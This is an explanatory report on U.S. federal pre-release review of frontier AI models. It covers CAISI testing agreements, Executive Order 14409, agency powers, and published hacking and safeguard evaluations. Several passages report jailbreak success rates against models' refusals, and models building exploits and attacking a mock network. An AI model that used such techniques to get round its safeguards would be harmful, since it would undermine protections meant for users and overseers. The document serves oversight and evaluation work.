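# Federal pre-release review of AI models in the United States and who enforces it

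## What pre-release review is and which federal bodies take part

In pre-release review, a government or someone working for it examines an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. The U.S. Commerce Department has tested some companies' models under voluntary agreements since 2024. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs several agencies to design a voluntary procedure for models with strong hacking abilities. Congress has passed no law that names an agency to approve or stop a release, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models by the developer Anthropic off the market.

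The review concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones of their time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), treats this as a standard that changes as models improve. A model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, so a threshold written as a fixed score becomes outdated. The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China as other developers of frontier models.

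### Why a government would want to look first

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the Center for American Progress, divides frontier AI risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects such as mass job loss. Laboratory tests will reveal little about job loss, so the case for pre-release review rests on misuse and malfunction.

Misuse means using the model to break into computers or to get help with a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. This risk prompted federal action. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces the White House's change of course to a new class of models that find software flaws very quickly and precisely, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first withheld from the public. Malfunction includes loss of control, in which a system pursues something its developer did not intend and people cannot readily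 stop it. The official mandates cover it much less. The threshold in the June order concerns only cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an apparent shift of federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

The main argument for reviewing models before release is that release is hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone with enough computing power can then run), nobody can recall the copies. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can still switch the model off, but doing so cuts off customers who have built on it. The June withdrawal cut customers off for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Early access also helps defenders, because a model that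 can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the hospital or bank that has to patch them. The June order therefore provides for "trusted partners", organizations that get a model before the public does.

Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tests on these versions show what a user could get by "jailbreaking" the finished product, or prompting it in ways that get around its refusals. Testers can measure how well those refusals hold up by testing the finished product itself.

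### The four functions

Any pre-release review involves four jobs: setting the thresholds for which models need review and what results count as dangerous, testing the model, deciding whether and on what conditions the developer may release it, and enforcing that decision.

A single agency can do most of this, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new drugs. It sets the standard, examines the manufacturer's trial data, grants or refuses approval, and can act against a company that sells a drug without approval. Rasser recalls that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, invoked that approach in May 2026 when he described a pre-release security review that the White House was then studying.

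No single federal body runs pre-release review of AI models in the United States. Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, has a model called Heron. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, has set a classified threshold for hacking ability. Larkspur lends Heron to the Commerce Department's testing center, whose staff report that it falls just below the hacking threshold but gives a biology student worrying help with a pathogen. Larkspur's managers release the model anyway, since no law gives the decision to anyone else. A week later, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau orders the company to get a license before any foreigner uses Heron.

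Four separate bodies were responsible for the four jobs, and information was lost between them. The finding on biology did not trigger any action because the threshold was about hacking. The testers who made the finding could not delay the release. The officials who finally acted had not tested the model and could use only an export license, although a patch or a short delay might have been enough.

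### Forms a review can take

The mildest form of review is a voluntary agreement in which the developer gives government testers access to a model, usually under confidentiality terms, but may release it regardless of what they find. The federal testing agreements and the procedure in the June order both work this way. The Congressional Research Service says this can leave gaps because a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the testers may have too little time to find a problem.

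A notification duty goes further by requiring the developer to tell the government about a model, and perhaps hand over its own test results, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 included such a duty for developers of the most powerful models.

Under an approval requirement, the developer may not release a model until the agency agrees, so the company bears the delay if the agency is slow or understaffed. The June order expressly bars reading its model-review section as authority for such a requirement.

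An order to withdraw a model comes after release, so it is not strictly pre-release review, but it affects how developers respond to the other forms. A developer that has seen the government pull a competitor's model will regard the next government "request" as less voluntary. Critics such as the Center for American Progress speak of de facto licensing, in which companies need the government's consent in practice although no law requires it.

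Government purchasing can also turn a voluntary review into a practical requirement for companies that sell to agencies. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes three routes. Congress can write a purchasing standard into law, the White House can have agencies put one into procurement rules and contract clauses, or a single contracting officer can give a bidder credit for having gone through the review, without any general rule. Tillipman thinks the last route may have the most effect early on, because a scoring advantage changes behavior before anyone announces a mandate. FedRAMP, the federal security authorization for cloud services, is a precedent. It began as White House budget-office guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and only later entered statute. The frontier developers are already federal suppliers, so they face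 this pressure, but a company willing to forgo federal business, both directly and through its customers, could still refuse review.

### What an executive order can do without a statute

An executive order is a written directive from the president, and much of its practical effect is on people who work in the executive branch. The president can tell agencies to build a test, meet with companies, or offer them a procedure, but these instructions don't by themselves bind private companies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

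The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order, finding that no statute or constitutional clause gave Truman that power. Courts have since relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had provided other ways to seize plants and he had not used them.

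An order that required a license for every frontier model, without a statute authorizing it, would start in the middle category at best. A company's lawyers might argue that it belongs in the lowest, because Congress chose voluntary standards when it legislated on federal AI standards. No court has ruled on that argument. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) says that the June order invokes no specific statute and that courts would immediately frustrate a permitting scheme that lacked one. On that view, the president had no power to impose the licensing that the order disclaims.

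A president who wants to compel companies therefore needs an existing law that allows it. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials for national defense and require companies to prioritize defense-related contracts. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden used it for the 2023 AI reporting requirement. There are limits to how broadly an old statute can be applied. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize measures of great economic or political significance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency-powers tariffs in February 2026.

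Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and a later president can do the same to the June order. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue to make the government follow the procedure. Richards explains that a company can sometimes challenge the action an agency takes to carry out an order.

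### The bodies and their powers

Any legal force behind pre-release review has to come from statutes, so it matters which agencies administer them. The table lists the federal bodies that take part in pre-release review or could affect it. It includes the Commerce Department's testing center, which opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has used the initials CAISSI since autumn 2026.

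| Body | Part in pre-release review | What the law lets it do to a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and its parent, NIST | Tests models and writes guidance | Test what the developer agrees to hand over, and publish voluntary standards |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | None by design; issued the June 2026 withdrawal order | Require a license for exports, demand records, and penalize violations |
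| NSA | Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | Apply that label, which by itself creates no legal duty |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps design the benchmark and the voluntary procedure | Offer cooperation; its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies |
| Treasury Department | Helps design the procedure; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Invite it into the clearinghouse; restrict certain foreign dealings through sanctions |
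| National Cyber Director | Advises on the threshold and the procedure | Consult and coordinate, with no power to give it orders |
| White House science office | Advises on the threshold and the procedure | Consult, with no power to give it orders |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None under the June order | Act against unfair or deceptive conduct, such as false claims about a model |

NIST's AI provision in the U.S. Code directs it to advance standards, support research and develop a "voluntary risk management framework". Its director may also set up testbeds and enter cooperative research arrangements. The provision does not require companies to submit models, and it sets no penalty for refusing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page likewise describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations focused on risks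 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The NSA's role is new. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that the NSA director, the head of an intelligence agency, makes the final designation rather than a civilian body like NIST. The director can also act without a request from the developer, since Tillipman finds nothing in the order that makes a designation depend on one. The developer can still withhold early access to the model.

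The two White House offices can influence the review but have little other power over it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists the science office among those building the classified evaluation. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* finds that the National Cyber Director's many statutory duties don't go beyond the advising and coordinating that most presidential aides do.

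Treasury and the FTC have coercive powers, but neither is well suited to the task. Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services provided to Russia, but the emergency-powers statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that sanctions would have been an even weaker basis for the June withdrawal than export controls. The FTC enforces the general ban on deceptive business conduct, and on July 1, 2026 it proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products are not exempt, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) reports. Sayyed (2026) notes in comments on the proposal that the FTC's recent AI cases, including DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies, concerned misrepresentations about what a product could do. The FTC might bring a deception case against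 a developer that lied about its safety tests, but probably not against one that truthfully described a dangerous model and released it.

The remaining body is BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department. Export-control law lets the department demand records, issue subpoenas and make arrests. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets civil fines for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and lets the department ban a violator from exporting controlled items. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also act quickly by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that ordinary rules go through. BIS can impose it without the notice and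 opportunity for a hearing that a fine requires, even though it may cost the company far more.

Congress wrote these export control powers to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and to serve foreign policy and international obligations, according to the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*. The statement contains no standard for whether a model is safe to release to Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the controls as developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is a service that people use over the internet at any hour. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework for the June order plausible on its face but doubts that remote use of a model is itself an export. The order did not cover American users, but they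 lost access because Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality.

A developer can legally refuse to let CAISI evaluate its model. Defying BIS risks prosecution, but BIS has no mandate to review models and no published standard for judging them. Rasser argues that Congress has to solve two separate problems, who evaluates models and who has the authority to act on the findings. More funding would not give CAISI the power to stop a release, and any agency with a clearer power to do so would still need someone competent to say when to use it.

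## The Commerce Department's voluntary testing agreements, 2023 to 2026

### From company promises to a testing center

Federal involvement in testing AI models began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products internally and externally before release, strengthen cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The companies could choose their own outside testers, and no agency had the job of checking whether they kept the promise.

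On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold was based on the amount of computing used in training, so a smaller model with dangerous capabilities could have fallen below it.

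BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version when President Trump took office and repealed the order. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Trump counted the duty to share test results among Biden's most "radical practices".

The Commerce Department's AI testing center survived the repeal of Biden's order. The department had set it up inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute soon after the order, and in August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an online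 wiki. That month the institute also founded an international network of similar bodies, which now includes nine countries and the European Union, according to CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. Besides testing American models, NIST has it examine foreign models for backdoors and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

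On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center had by then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had still not released.

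### How a test under an agreement runs

A test starts when the developer gives CAISI access to a model, which the developer can do without handing over the weights. For the comparisons in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent prompts to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, while the companies kept the weights.

This access can still go further than a customer's. Developers often train commercial models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block certain requests or answers. When CAISI measured what the American models could do, it had the filters switched off but left the trained refusals in place, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

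CAISI measures general ability in software, science and mathematics as well as the hacking, biological and chemical risks in its mandate. Its published hacking tests are much more developed than those for biology and chemistry. The GLM-5.2 report covers biological risk only in a refusal test, which scores whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. It includes no test of help with chemical weapons. CAISI can run classified tests under the agreements, so its unpublished work may cover more.

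The public testing methods are also still in development. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale released in October 2026 for judging chemistry risks. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

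The May 2026 announcement sets no standard length for a test, but CAISI's work on Chinese models gives some idea of the time involved. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later and published the results on July 17 (CAISI 2026). CAISI and its British partner produced a first report on a narrower test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, seven days after that model's release. In pre-release testing, the developer decides when access begins and when the product launches, and therefore how long the testers have. A company that gives access a week before launch will probably get a test about as narrow as the one of Kimi K3.

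The results go to the developer and can also reach other parts of the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes.

If the results are bad, the developer can fix the model, postpone it or release it anyway. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. A poor result might hurt the developer more when it tries to sell to the government. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports procurement evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

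### A worked example: the GLM-5.2 evaluation

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning Z.ai published its weights, so CAISI needed no agreement to test it. The center downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check the setup, it first reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scorable answers.

The main hacking test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches, from reproducing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses. A second test, CTF-Archive, draws on 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench is a software test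 in which the model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model on the answers.

Selected scores, in percent, from the assessment by CAISI:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
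| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The mathematics test is now so easy that it doesn't distinguish between these models. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was a little over half of Opus 4.8's and a little over a third of Mythos Preview's.

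CAISI combines such results into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together and scales them so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

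CAISI can also use the scale to express a gap in months, by finding the earlier American model with about the same score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, in overall ability, and it matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag of four to seven months in its own hacking tests.

Developers' own figures can be more flattering than CAISI's. DeepSeek's results indicated that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to one from eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worse.

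CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 also tested the model's safeguards. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. But it never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Because anyone running an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

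The Kimi K3 test added a simulated break-in. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The mock network had no defenders and a deliberately planted way in, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report that month put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, which suggests that gaps of two or three points mean little.

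Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes published their findings on July 23. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27 and could still have held them back, but neither institute had any authority over the company.

In its most recent published evaluation, dated September 17, 2026, CAISI rated Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai had released it in August. Anthropic researchers then got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits with what CAISI saw in GLM-5.2.

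### What the agreements leave to the companies

Developers can stay out of the agreements without penalty, and many have. Of the fifteen companies that promised outside testing in 2023, only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced agreements with CAISI by May 2026. The fifth signatory, xAI, had not been part of the 2023 commitments. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not a signatory.

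The public also learns little about the tests that do take place. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. The named models whose evaluations NIST has listed since 2025 are all Chinese, and American models appear in those reports as points of comparison. The public can find out that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, but not what CAISI told Anthropic about the model or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

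Defenders of the arrangement think a power to block releases would do more harm than these gaps. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that an agency able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Loesel cites China, which first had platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for generative AI in 2023. Regulators then started to withhold approval until a model also met their ideological requirements. Loesel thinks CAISI already gets the tests done without a new law or delays for companies. Another argument is that a company may be more willing to share a model with its filters off if the testers cannot use the results to delay its launch.

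CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, although it had no power to require companies to submit models. Anthropic and OpenAI let it test some of their strongest models with the filters off, which ordinary customers cannot do. How fully companies have cooperated is less clear, because the announcement of these evaluations does not name the models or separate tests done before release from those done afterward. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which products launched without being tested first.

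Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements more than 20 months after Anthropic and OpenAI did. Loesel recounts that in the same week, *The New York Times* reported White House plans for a review that would in effect require government approval. The companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the report is unlikely to have caused the agreements. The prospect of compulsory review may still have made a voluntary one more attractive. If so, the agreements succeeded partly because of the kind of power that Loesel wants the government to do without.

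Loesel endorses a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which companies would agree to share any model with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. This would give CAISI more predictable access and time to warn other agencies. The companies would still decide which capabilities count as new, and they would have to do so before CAISI had tested the model.

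## Executive Order 14409 of June 2026

### The model that prompted the order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing their systems first. Anthropic had been discussing the model with federal officials, but no federal procedure existed for a release of this kind.

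An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

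The hacking skill of Anthropic's model came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack, so other developers could expect their own models to acquire it. OpenAI soon offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to selected companies and agencies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

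Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but outside testers also found a large jump in hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated break-in, a test later used on Kimi K3. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on the undefended mock network and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

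Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with bank executives in April. By early May the White House was weighing a formal government review of new models. Axios reported that some officials preferred giving the government first access but no power to block a release. Hassett made his comparison with drug approval on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

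### The draft that Trump pulled

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he told reporters, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, he had spoken with Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, his former AI czar, who still advised him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too.

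Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Other accounts blamed the cancellation on chief executives who could not attend. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some of Trump's political allies also supported it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to him urging him to sign.

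Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then revived the order. *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) describes a June 1 meeting at which Trump settled on a compromise, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump signed the order in private the next day.

The compromise changed very little in the May draft, which Gizmodo reproduces in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Apart from minor wording, the signed order differs in two places. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST.

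Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. But the draft Trump rejected was already voluntary and had an identical licensing clause. Sacks's side had presumably won those arguments before May 21, and it gained only the shorter window in the extra twelve days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but lost the larger fight.

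### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 sets up the review. It gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The procedure they wrote, the August framework, remains unpublished.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term. It lists no models and specifies no amount of computing power or test score.

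Under the same clause, the NSA director makes "such a determination", which, read strictly, means choosing the threshold. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden read it as also covering the designation of individual models, as do Duncan and Zakrzewski. Someone has to designate the models, and the order names no one else to do it.

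It is also unclear how large an advance a model must be to be covered. Sacks wrote on X that officials meant the order to cover only a step change in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not routine updates, but the signed text has no such limit. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, every later model above it is covered, however small the improvement over its predecessor.

A model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of commentaries from the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen points out that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated testing could become a potent hacking tool inside an automated system with access to real networks. Nguyen therefore wants the designation to cover whole systems. The definition has to be broad enough to catch dangerous models but not so broad that it overwhelms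 the few qualified testers.

Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which doesn't specify how much a company will learn about its own result. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the secret threshold a mistake because even most researchers at the companies won't know whether they are crossing it. The agencies could keep the test questions secret, as CAISI does with PortBench, and still publish the general level of ability that triggers a review.

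Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold for designation. The order sets no deadline for an answer.

Under section 3(b)(ii), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The agencies must protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against misuse by insiders.

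The government can have a model for up to 30 days before its release to partners, not before its public release. Many accounts missed this, including an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), which described a review of up to a month before public release. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company from earlier, plans to give its model Heron to a group of banks and hospitals on October 1. Larkspur could give the government the model on September 1 or wait until September 25, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. The order sets no date for the public release, which could come a week or a year after the partner release. Just Security warns that partners could have privileged access indefinitely.

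Something like this had already happened with Mythos Preview. Eight weeks after the announcement, it was still restricted to partners. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had invited 150 more organizations to join them.

Under section 3(b)(iii), developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the trusted partners. The order has no criteria for choosing them and no rule for settling disagreements. A bank or software company with early access can use a better model than its competitors, and Ropes & Gray warns that this may create tiers of customers. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but many of them lack the staff to use one.

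Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a license requirement, but Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. Sacks therefore overstated the clause's effect when he wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, a
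statement reported in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

### Who leads and who is left out

The order gives agencies different roles in different tasks, which has led to conflicting accounts of who is in charge. Ropes & Gray describes a group led by the NSA, while other commentators emphasize Treasury. The Federal Register text assigns the work as follows.

| Task | Leads | Must be consulted | Other participants |
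|---|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National Cyber Director (for the White House Chief of Staff), the president's science and technology adviser, NIST (for the Commerce Secretary) | Other agencies, which the leads coordinate with "as appropriate" |
| Make the threshold determination | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science and technology adviser, CISA director | Other Pentagon representatives, consulted "as appropriate" |
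| Form the cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | AI companies and infrastructure operators, voluntarily |

The lead agencies must consult NIST on the benchmark, but the NSA director need not consult it on the determination. The order does not mention CAISI by name. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House policy adviser, writes in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (with Bansal and colleagues) that the arrangement creates a second track alongside CAISI's and may confuse companies about which agency to approach. A developer with a CAISI agreement might now have to arrange a hacking test with the NSA and a biological-risk test with CAISI.

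The order clearly assigns only one of the four functions, setting the threshold. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", but the text doesn't specify whose staff will run the tests. Developers still decide whether to release a model, and the order gives no agency the power to punish a developer that refuses to take part. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions, but of people who use AI to break into computers.

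The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that wanted to hold the government to the 30-day limit or the confidentiality protections would need a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

### The clearinghouse and the national security memorandum

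Treasury had 30 days to form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws are real and distribute patches.

Finding flaws may be easier than getting them patched. Ferren points out that school districts and water plants often fail to install existing patches. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched when it announced the model. Critics also questioned the choice of Treasury, because CISA and NIST already run overlapping programs for cataloging flaws and NIST's database has a large backlog. Ferren suggests that Treasury got the job because it is one of the few places with capacity left after cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce.

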